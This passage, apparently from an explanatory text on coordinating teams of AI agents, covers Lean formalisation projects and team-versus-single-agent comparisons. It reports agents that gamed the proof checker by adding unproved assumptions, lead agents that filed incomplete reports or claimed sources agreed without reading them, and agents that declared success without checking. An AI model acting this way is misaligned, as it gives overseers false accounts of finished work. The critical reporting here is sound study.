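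Suppose an agent in the mouse-brain project mixed up the columns for disrupted and normal cells. Losing *Dctn1* would then seem to reduce cholesterol production. The agent would search for research linking a lack of cholesterol to neurodegeneration, and could probably find some, because the literature is large enough to support a plausible explanation of either result.

In a project divided by item, a mistake in reading the columns spreads further if one agent prepares the data for everyone. If each of the 1,946 agents reads the columns separately, with a 1% chance of a mistake, about 19 reports will be wrong, and they may stand out from the rest. If one agent reads them for everyone, either all the reports will contain the mistake (a 1% chance) or none will. The average number of wrong reports is the same, but a shared mistake is much harder to notice because all the agents agree.

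It therefore makes sense to check shared assumptions before the agents start. People sometimes do this in the instructions. In a solar cell study, the scientists warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure from the raw data, and told it to use the values in their summary table if the two disagreed.

Software can also enforce the check. *Knowing When to Stop* presents Pertura, an agent for the same kind of gene-disruption data as the mouse-brain atlas. Pertura can't start interpreting the data until the scientist in charge has settled basic questions, such as which cells are the controls and whether the experiment switched genes off or made them more active. When the developers removed this restriction, the agent logged the same failed checks but continued the analysis.

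## Keeping a shared record when the parts depend on each other

Most parts of a long mathematical proof rely on other parts, unlike the gene analyses in the mouse-brain atlas. An agent that needs a lemma has to know whether another agent has already proved it, is still working on it or has just found it to be false.

Mathematicians have tested large teams of agents on such work by having them formalise proofs, which means rewriting each proof in a language that a computer can check. The most common language for this is Lean. A published proof skips steps that readers can fill in for themselves, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The team can therefore test every piece of work quickly and automatically.

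### Tasks, claims and workspaces

A team working on connected parts needs a list of open tasks, so that agents can find their next job without asking anyone, and a way to claim a task. If agents just read the list and choose, two may pick the same lemma at the same time. A database can prevent this by checking that a task is free and marking it as taken in one indivisible operation. The slower agent is refused and picks another task. Claims also need a time limit, or an agent that crashes will hold its task forever.

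The agents have to agree on what the entries in a shared record mean. One open project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, uses a program to check its task records so that "claimed", "blocked" and "expired" mean the same thing to agents running on different models.

Each agent also needs its own workspace, because agents that edit the same files can overwrite one another's work. Programmers usually solve this with Git, which gives each person a separate line of changes, called a branch, and later merges it into the main copy. Each branch should be tested before it is merged, since other agents will build on the main copy. Merging ordinary software is harder to get right, as a later section explains.

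Finally, the team needs a record of dependencies, which shows what each task relies on and therefore which tasks are ready.

### A small dependency graph

Suppose a team wants to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. The lead agent splits the proof into five statements. All remainders in the table are after division by 4.

| Statement | Relies on | At the start |
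|---|---|---|
| A. If two numbers have remainder 1, so does their product | Nothing | Ready |
| B. Every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes | Nothing | Ready |
| C. Every positive number with remainder 3 has a prime factor with remainder 3 | A and B | Waiting |
| D. Multiply any list of primes together, then by 4, and subtract 1: the result has remainder 3, and no prime on the list divides it | Nothing | Ready |
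| E. Infinitely many primes have remainder 3 | C and D | Waiting |

The proof of C uses B to break the number into primes, which must all be odd. If they all had remainder 1, then by A the number would too, so at least one has remainder 3. To prove E, an agent takes any finite list of primes and builds the number in D. By C, that number has a prime factor with remainder 3. This prime isn't on the list, so no finite list can be complete.

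In a dependency graph, each statement is a point, with arrows to the statements it relies on. The arrows must never form a loop, or the team could prove C from E and E from C. If each of the five proofs takes an hour, one agent needs five hours. Three agents can prove A, B and D in the first hour, but only one has work in each of the next two hours.

Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics, reduces this waiting by storing statements separately from their proofs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that an agent can write a "proof-sketch" that uses statements nobody has proved yet. One agent could prove C assuming A and B are true, while others prove A and B. The platform would count C as proved once A and B were proved too. Five agents could then finish the whole example in about an hour instead of three.

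The risk is that a statement is wrong. If B covered every whole number, it would be false for 0, and the agent working on C might have to start again. Something similar happened when agents on Prove2Me formalised the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about networks. One agent's sketch relied on a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

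Nobody can edit a statement after Prove2Me publishes it, so a correction has to be a new statement. This protects agents from changes to results they are already using. The person who sets up a project also approves official versions of the main lemmas, called milestones. Without milestones, two agents might write the same lemma in forms that can't be used interchangeably.

Recording why an attempt failed also helps. An agent may fail to prove a lemma because it needs a hint, because the lemma is false or because the lead agent split the problem badly. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which agents report the cause to a coordinator that sees the whole proof and can correct the lemma or replan that branch. With Claude Opus 5, the system proved 34 of 48 theorems in a test set, compared with 19 for Claude Code using the same model. The comparison covers the whole system, so the failure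 reports may explain only part of the gain.

Real graphs are far larger than the five-statement example. Nie Tianjiao, Zhang Ao and colleagues at Tsinghua University formalised four theorems in group theory with a system called FormaTheoria. Their graph had 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, and the longest chain was 458 levels deep. If every statement took equally long, working in parallel could make the project up to 66 times faster. The reported speed-up was 4.2 times, probably in part because the system made changes one at a time if they could affect the whole project.

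### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, which ran to 129 pages and relied on much other research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise it in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years.

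Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated work. No agent's context window could hold the whole proof, so without a reliable record each agent had to rely on incomplete and increasingly outdated information about what the others had done.

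After Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, dozens of agents finished it in 11 days. They used about 6 billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. They proved 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

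Prove2Me's graph helped the agents decide what to prove next, and a searchable description of every statement let them reuse existing results. The platform also saved computing time by keeping statements and proofs in separate files. Lean normally has to recheck everything that depends on a file when that file changes, but adding a proof leaves the statement's file unchanged, so agents who use the statement don't have to recheck their own work.

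Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in which agents usually checked that one another's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. They also found dependencies missing from the plan. On the fourth day, for example, one agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days relied on a theorem expected to take months.

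These time estimates weren't reliable either. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem by Barry Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models are poor at predicting how long their work will take. About three minutes after the platform marked the last part as proved, three agents noticed this within 25 seconds of one another, without a lead agent having to tell them.

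People wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group developed Prove2Me, occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise. The agents also built on human work, including Mathlib and 106 files they adapted from Buzzard's project and another earlier project.

The change from failure to success is good evidence that coordination mattered. It is weaker evidence for Prove2Me in particular, because Anthropic also used new software to run the agents, and the people reporting the result include the platform's developers.

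### The repeat with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second formalisation, done without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers finished it in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was one-seventh as long, at just under 2 million lines.

The team used general-purpose tools instead of the special platform. Each agent had its own Git branch and submitted its proofs to the main copy, where a program graded them. A shared Postgres database held the instructions, tasks and notes, and agents used it to claim tasks and log finished work. The developers told the lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts, but gave the team no other guidance on how to organise itself. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time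 remaining.

Hardware limited the team before coordination did. When all the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs that size had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Checking Lean code uses a lot of computing resources, so agents compete for the machine even when their lemmas are independent, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. For the larger run, the developers gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine, so the agents needed the database and Git to share their work between machines.

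Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second team was about nine times as fast. Its larger size can't explain all of the speedup, because the second team ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the first used a research model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1.

The second team also had a head start. Its developers supplied the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements, the definitions these used, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. The first team had to work out its intermediate statements as it went along, while other agents waited for them. Supplying good statements in advance therefore reduces waiting as well as the total amount of work.

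Token use also suggests that the amount of work done grew much more slowly than the number of agents. The first team wrote about 23 million output tokens an hour. The second, with 1,000 agents, wrote about 70 million, or 70,000 per agent. That is three times the first team's output from more than ten times as many agents. Many helpers may have spent long periods waiting for a task or for Lean to finish a check, though they may also have spent more time reading, which output tokens don't measure. Isolating the effect of team size would require running the same model from the same starting statements with different numbers of helpers.

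In smaller projects, the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how much a team produces. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me took 13 days to formalise a textbook in 151,000 lines of Lean. An earlier project used 30,000 agents to formalise another textbook in 130,000 lines over 7 days. The six agents ran on newer models and the books differed in difficulty, so Chen and colleagues don't credit the difference to their platform alone.

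### What people did in the Axiom project

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used a team with much more human direction. It formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the team produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

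机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that the staff set out a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks on 1 October, and that agents began claiming tasks the next day through GitHub, a website for sharing code. Some agents split theorems, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass the task of proving it to another agent.

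Early in the project, agents repeatedly "finished" tasks by adding assumptions that nobody had proved. In the example with primes, an agent asked to prove C might add the condition that at least one of the number's prime factors has remainder 3. The proof would then be trivial, and Lean would accept it because the conclusion follows from the condition. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions and reassign the work.

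The agents then produced code faster than Lean could check it. Changing one basic theorem could mean rechecking everything that depended on it. To avoid repeating checks, engineers gave the agents a shared store of results that Lean had already checked. They also ran more of the remaining checks in parallel.

On 13 October, progress almost stopped for another reason. Dozens of agents kept writing proofs all day, but the team completed only one milestone task. The remaining tasks were so large that agents couldn't tell which of their small results brought the goal closer. Axiom divided the tasks further and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result needed. A list of open tasks is evidently not enough if agents can't judge the progress of the whole project from the tasks they complete.

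The published proof also contained errors. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. One lemma equated two quantities, but an agent found a case where they differed. Replacing the equality with an inequality fixed the lemma but not a later argument that relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases. With a record of dependencies, a team can find every result that such a correction affects.

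The most serious problem was in a 1986 argument by the mathematician John Walter. Agents found a counterexample to one of its steps, and Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts who had contributed to the classification. A theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents proved a new theorem to complete it. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

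*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematical work. The 24 days also exclude the time spent on earlier formalisations that the agents built on, including about 1.2 million lines from a project called Qiuzhen-CFSG. Axiom's time therefore measures what a staffed company could do with agents and an existing library, and it can't be compared directly with either Fermat run.

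### What the proof checker makes possible

Lean rejects bad proofs before anyone builds on them, so a team can accept work from agents it has no reason to trust. Bad proofs make the team lose time, but they don't add a false theorem to the record, no matter how many of the 999 helpers write them.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the original claim. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the final theorem, its definitions and the milestones. An agent that hasn't seen the original source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and people then compare the translation with the original. Nobody has to check the thousands of lemmas in between, because a badly worded lemma either helps to prove the approved theorem or is useless.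 For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program also confirmed that the final statement matched Mathlib's version. According to 机器之心, the Axiom project's review status is still the team's own assessment, so outside mathematicians have yet to settle whether all its definitions are right.

Most sciences can't limit human checking in this way, because a false finding partway through an argument can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose each step in a chain has a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent. A chain of 458 steps, the length of the longest in FormaTheoria's graph, would still have a 37% chance of containing at least one error. At Kosmos's 79.4% accuracy, a ten-step chain would be entirely correct about 10% of the time.

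The dependencies are also harder to list. A Lean proof names every result it uses, but a biological finding may depend on conditions that nobody thought to record, such as the age of the cells or the temperature of the room.

A team in another field can still use the same task lists, claims and separate workspaces. If a finding turns out to be wrong, a dependency record would also show which later findings relied on it. Before accepting a result, a program could rerun the analysis to check that it produces the reported number. But Kosmos's false correlation in the study of cold mice would have passed that test, because the same code would have mixed up the same animals again.

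## When a team does better than one agent

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days wrote about 6 billion output tokens. A single agent given that many tokens might have reached the same proof, only later. To find out whether dividing the work improves the result, researchers have to compare the team with a single agent on a matched budget, meaning the same allowance of tokens, money or steps.

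### A fair opponent for a team

Many published comparisons set a team against one agent that answers once. Suppose five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. If they beat the single agent, the reason may be the discussion, the extra attempts or both. A simple way to use five attempts without discussion is to ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer.

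Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows the difference with data from Choi and colleagues, who ran debates of this kind on 14 combinations of model and test. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debate raised this to 71.5%. But a vote among the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, scored 74.7% and took less computation than the debate.

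Debates are expensive because the agents have to read as well as write. Let $K$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds and $r$ the share of one attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. A debate then costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts. The first term counts the agents' own turns, and the second counts the other agents' answers that each one reads from the second round on. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, the debate costs as much as 23 attempts, so its fair opponent is a vote among 23 answers.

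A comparison can be useful even if the budgets aren't equal. If a single agent does at least as well as the team on a smaller budget, the team had no advantage on that test. A win for the team counts in its favour only if the single agent's budget was at least as large.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. In 123 cases, a team beat a single attempt and the same study also reported a rival that was given several attempts. The team did not beat that rival in 53 of those cases. Across all comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than their rivals. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't describe the whole literature.

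Giving the agents expert roles may not help much either. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that, on difficult science questions, a team of task-specific experts scored 53.40% and a team of plain "assistants" scored 54.41%.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason for such results. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's members write after reading $C$. Information theory then guarantees that

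$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises.

One study compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving the single agent and each team the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning by either a single agent or a team.

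The argument assumes that one agent can read everything and use it well. Tran and Kiela point out that a team can catch up when a long or cluttered context makes the single agent overlook things. Both assumptions often hold less well in research projects, so exam questions are a poor guide to such projects. Tests in which agents use tools are more informative.

### Five ways to organise the same task

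The largest such test is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent agents:** three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Lead agent and helpers:** a lead agent directs three helpers for up to five rounds.
- **Peers:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
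- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the helpers, who can also send one another some messages.

The researchers ran all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The paper's first version in December 2025 covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and test. A later version added two more tests, bringing the total to 260 combinations.

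The table gives the single agent's average score and the change when a team did the task. The changes are relative, so a rise of 80.8% from 34.9% means a score of 63.1%.

| Test | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
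| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Teams of peers did better than other kinds of team on web research (9.2% better than one agent) and office tasks (5.6% better). Averaged over all the tests and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

The work logs suggest that finance and Minecraft came out so differently because only the finance task had enough independent work to share. To analyse a company, one helper can read the news while a second goes through official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results, and the lead agent combines their findings. A single agent would have explored the same evidence one part at a time, and less deeply. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the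 stone and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left one agent doing the only necessary work.

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the budgets, but the teams seem to have done more work. The single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while the three peers could take 27 between them and a lead agent's helpers could take 45. The single agent actually averaged 7.2 turns, and the team with a lead agent averaged 27.7.

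This makes the Minecraft result more convincing, because the single agent won with fewer turns. The finance result is harder to interpret. The 80.8% gain is large, and the task clearly suits a team, but a single agent with 28 turns might have closed part of the gap.

### How errors grow

Kim and colleagues also estimate how much errors grow in each kind of team: 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a lead agent with helpers. These are estimates of how much extra work the failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' work logs, and not counts of wrong answers.

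The number of wrong answers grows far less. On the four original tests, the single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, the team with a lead agent failed 53.7%, and the independent agents failed 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many as the single agent.

The ranking still makes sense. A lead agent reads its helpers' work before combining it and can notice when something is missing. Teams with a lead agent lost track of an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. The hybrid's agents misunderstood one another or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a lead agent alone. But once Kim and colleagues allowed for the other differences between the teams, error growth no longer helped predict how well a team would do.

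### When one agent is already good enough

The best-known finding by Kim and colleagues is that adding agents tends to lower performance when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. A better single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since no team can improve by 80.8% on an agent that already solves more than 55% of the tasks.

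The threshold comes from a formula fitted to all 260 results, and its statistical support is weaker than it first appears. The term that expresses the ceiling has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely arise by chance. But the results come from only six tests, and results from the same test tend to be similar. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding because another term passes their stricter checks, but that term shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for the systems in general.

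Some results went against the averages. A single agent solved 62.9% of the office tasks, and a team of peers still did slightly better. On the command-line tasks, a single agent solved only 34.4%, but a lead agent with helpers did clearly worse. Still, the threshold correctly sorted 15 of 16 model-test pairings in the two added tests, though each test used only 20 tasks.

Teams can still help stronger models if the task is hard enough. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of four teams after seeing the scores. Their formula had chosen the best arrangement in 87% of the held-out cases from the original data, but here it predicted that the hybrid would win with all three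 models, and the hybrid won with none of them.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculated 18 of the comparisons on software and command-line tasks and found the team ahead in only five. The recalculation used the same data, so it was not a replication.

In a separate test on scientific work, teams also helped two weaker models but not the strongest one. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 102 data-analysis tasks taken from published papers. A cheaper model did each task, either alone or in a team that Claude Opus 4.5 had designed for it. Working in a team raised GPT-4o's success rate from 3.8% to 18.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 7.8% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2, by far the best of the three when working alone, fell from 38.2% to 32.4%.

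Part of the weaker models' gain probably didn't come from dividing the analysis. The agents had to install their own software, which a lone GPT-4o agent did badly. In an earlier study that provided a ready-made software environment and counted the best of three tries, single GPT-4o agents solved 22.6% of the tasks, more than the team did here.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did beat its solo score, reaching 43.1%, when the system could redesign the team up to ten times in response to its performance. But this cost $1.70 per task, enough for 34 attempts by the single agent at $0.05 each. Some of those would surely have succeeded where the first one failed, although the system would have needed a way to identify them.

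### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic has twice compared coordinated agents with simpler arrangements. The first comparison involved its research system of June 2025, the search feature mentioned at the start, which did especially well on broad questions. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The gap would be narrower if the baseline were a single research agent, but the team's advantage still came with a much larger token budget. Tran and Kiela read Anthropic's account as attributing much of the benefit of teams to the extra computing.

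The second case, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), is more informative because the paper reports token use for both the team and the independent agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and assigned each a particular section of code.

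| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

Both sides used the model Claude Mythos Preview. On these figures, the coordinated group used a third as many tokens per flaw found. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, and about half of the flaws the coordinated group found were outside them. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when only flaws in the core directories are counted.

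The group's main advantage was therefore its freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. To measure what the forum added, Anthropic would have to let independent agents search anywhere too.

The coordinated group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. This is a good reason to use both methods when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible.

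This task suits a team because each flaw is a separate item, and an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work. In a research project, by contrast, the next step often depends on the last result, and the team also has to decide which agent should act on that result.

### Choosing who acts next

Many research systems have their agents work in a fixed sequence. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could decide the sequence themselves as they worked. The researchers modified three existing systems, Agent Laboratory, EvoScientist and ARK, but kept each one's models, agents and tools. The tasks came from papers in fields such as physics, neuroscience and mathematics. Each system received the paper's question, related literature and raw data, but not the paper.

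Liu and colleagues first ran every system in its original form, then added features one step at a time. The first step let the agents exchange messages. In the second, the agent that had just finished also chose the next one to act, based on the files so far, the open problems and the remaining budget. The last step added written contracts stating what an agent must produce and which files it may change, along with a verifier that checked the output. The next agent received the verifier's verdict as advice, and the verdict didn't block anything.

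| System | Tasks | Original | Messages | Agents choose who is next | Contracts and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 10 | 5.47 | 9.63 | 12.08 | 9.88 |
| EvoScientist | 10 | 15.99 | 12.07 | 18.53 | 15.96 |
| ARK | 5 | 16.66 | 17.40 | 18.42 | 17.98 |

All three systems had their highest mean score when the agents chose who acted next, and all did worse after the contracts and checks were added. The first result is plausible because a fixed sequence might, for example, send the draft to the writer again when a figure contradicts the text and the project needs an agent that can rerun the code.

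However, Liu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and a few tasks had a large effect on the means. When agents could choose, EvoScientist gained 25 points in total over its ten tasks, 19 of them from one mathematics problem. The later fall depends even more on one task, in physics. Without it, EvoScientist's mean would have risen slightly after the contracts and checks were added, and Agent Laboratory's would have barely changed.

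The versions ranked differently in a smaller trial on another set of tasks, with only six pairings of task and system. The version with contracts and checks improved most on the original systems, by 25.9 points, compared with 18.1 for the version in which agents only chose who went next. Letting agents choose who goes next looks promising, but the results don't show that contracts and checks do harm.

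The budgets had the same upper limit, but actual use varied. With every feature switched on, EvoScientist read 38.6 million tokens per task instead of 11.5 million and got the same score. Agent Laboratory read fewer tokens than in its original form and scored higher, so better coordination doesn't always require reading more tokens.

### A team without a planner

The agents in *AutoScientists* go further and decide what to investigate as well as who does it. The team normally has nine agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts study the results so far and propose experiments, and the other six agents carry them out. Every experiment is a change to a computer program, such as a new way to train a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic.

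The agents criticise one another's ideas in their shared forum before using computing time on them, then form groups around the most promising directions. Each group keeps a queue of experiments and a list of dead ends, which all the agents can read. If a group goes, say, ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or dissolve groups.

The main comparison was with Autoresearch, a single agent that uses the same model as the team and improves a program step by step. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team's programs ranked on average at the 74.4th percentile of human entries on public leaderboards, compared with the 66.1st for Autoresearch. The difference was largest in drug discovery, where the team scored 64.5 and Autoresearch 46.2. In protein engineering, both scored 97.0.

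In a second test, the team and Autoresearch each tried to improve the training of a small language model. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65. Both then started from a good program the team had found earlier. The team made seven more improvements, while Autoresearch made none in 100 experiments. This suggests that the single agent had run out of productive ideas, and that more computing alone might not have helped.

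The team also extended an existing method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. Across 217 datasets, the average correlation between prediction and measurement rose from 0.657 to 0.700. The comparison is with the earlier method, so it shows that the team can do useful work, but a single agent might have done the same.

These tests gave the team and the single agent the same amount of time on graphics processors for their experiments. They didn't set the same limit on the tokens used to think and talk, and nine agents in a forum probably used more tokens than a single agent. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which resource is scarce. If every experiment ties up an expensive machine for hours, a team that gets twice as much out of each experiment is worth a larger token bill. The same would be true in the barley project, where a greenhouse experiment takes weeks and a discussion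 among agents takes minutes.

### Conditions that favour a team

A team is most likely to improve the result when the work splits into parts that can each be done without the results of the others. The finance test is the clearest case. In the mouse-brain project, experts also preferred the team's reports on separate genes to a single agent's. The *PNAS* study of programming teams found the same pattern for speed.

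The case for a team is stronger when there is too much material for one agent to read carefully, as there would be with the papers on 4,000 genes. It is weaker when one agent already does the job well, although the 45% threshold is only a rough guide.

A reliable verifier also helps, because the team can then try many approaches and keep only the good ones. *WybeCoder* (2026) measured how long such a team keeps benefiting from more calls to the model. The team's agents write programs and prove them correct, splitting each proof into smaller goals. Starting a second, separate attempt became more useful than continuing the first after about 1,200 calls for this team, compared with about 22 for agents working in sequence.

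A team can be worth using even when it does no better than one agent given the same number of tokens. A laboratory may pay three times as much to get an answer today instead of tomorrow, and one that can run only ten experiments may spend more on tokens to choose them well. Where tokens are the main cost, a sensible first step is to let one agent use the whole budget on several attempts, then test whether a team with the same budget can beat the best of them.

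## Conflicts and lost work between agents

A team can do worse than a single agent because one member made an ordinary mistake or because something went wrong between the agents. For example, a result may not reach the agent that needs it, or two pieces of work may each be correct but not fit together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the first classification of such failures based on records of teams at work.

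### Three groups of failure

Six experts read more than 150 records from five systems, most of which write software, and noted the failures they saw, without a preset list. To test whether the definitions of these failures were clear, three annotators then separately labelled a sample of 15 records, a few at a time. Their agreement was only 0.24 at first, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote the definitions until the score reached 0.88. An automatic judge using OpenAI's o1 model labelled further records, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

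The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of all failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 42% | Repeating a finished step, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Not asking about an unclear request, withholding information |
| Checking | 21% | Stopping too early, skipping a check, checking wrongly |

By this count, more than a third of the failures arose between agents, but a single agent could have made many of them. The most common failure in the misalignment group, at 14% of all failures, was an agent taking a different action from the one its reasoning had led to. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which require at least two agents, together made up less than 2%. The most common failure overall, at 17%, was repeating a finished step.

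The rates come from old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same classification to 310 newer records, all from a single agent diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models tested, contained 2.6 kinds of failure on average, compared with 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. Repetition was often harmless, occurring in over 90% of the successful runs with another model, Kimi K2, because finding a fault can require taking the same measurement several times. The strongest predictor of failure was incorrect checking, where the agent declared success without comparing its answer with the evidence.

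Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't remove all these failures, since capable people also fail in badly designed organisations. Changing the team's design does seem to help more than rewording the agents' instructions. Sebin and colleagues report that rewording improved performance by up to about 16%, while structural changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others of the state of the work, improved it by up to 53%.

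Neither study used a research project, so how often these failures occur in research is unknown. In the barley project, incorrect checking would probably involve a verifier rerunning the analysis, getting the same nine genes and approving them without opening the biologist's notes.

### Results that never reach the lead agent

Newer models still lose work when they pass it to another agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had private documents and acted for a different person or organisation, and none could finish the task alone.

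Lead agents routinely filed the final document before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some never asked the other agents. In one legal task, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although an agent in its directory had it. Whether a lead agent contacted the others depended mainly on whether its instructions mentioned that another agent held the missing documents.

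No agent in these runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and reported that four outlets agreed, but it never opened the sites. Agents can check one another's work when the project is set up for it, as they did with the statements in the Fermat proof. Shekkizhar and colleagues found failures by automatic tagging, so they may have missed some, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

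The equivalent in research, which they didn't test, would be a lead agent that writes "no published evidence" about a gene because the helper with the relevant paper hasn't returned its results yet. A reader couldn't distinguish this from a real gap in the literature. The loss is smaller than in the first Fermat attempts, where the agents lost track of the whole project, but it may be harder to notice because the report looks complete.

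### Two agents changing the same program

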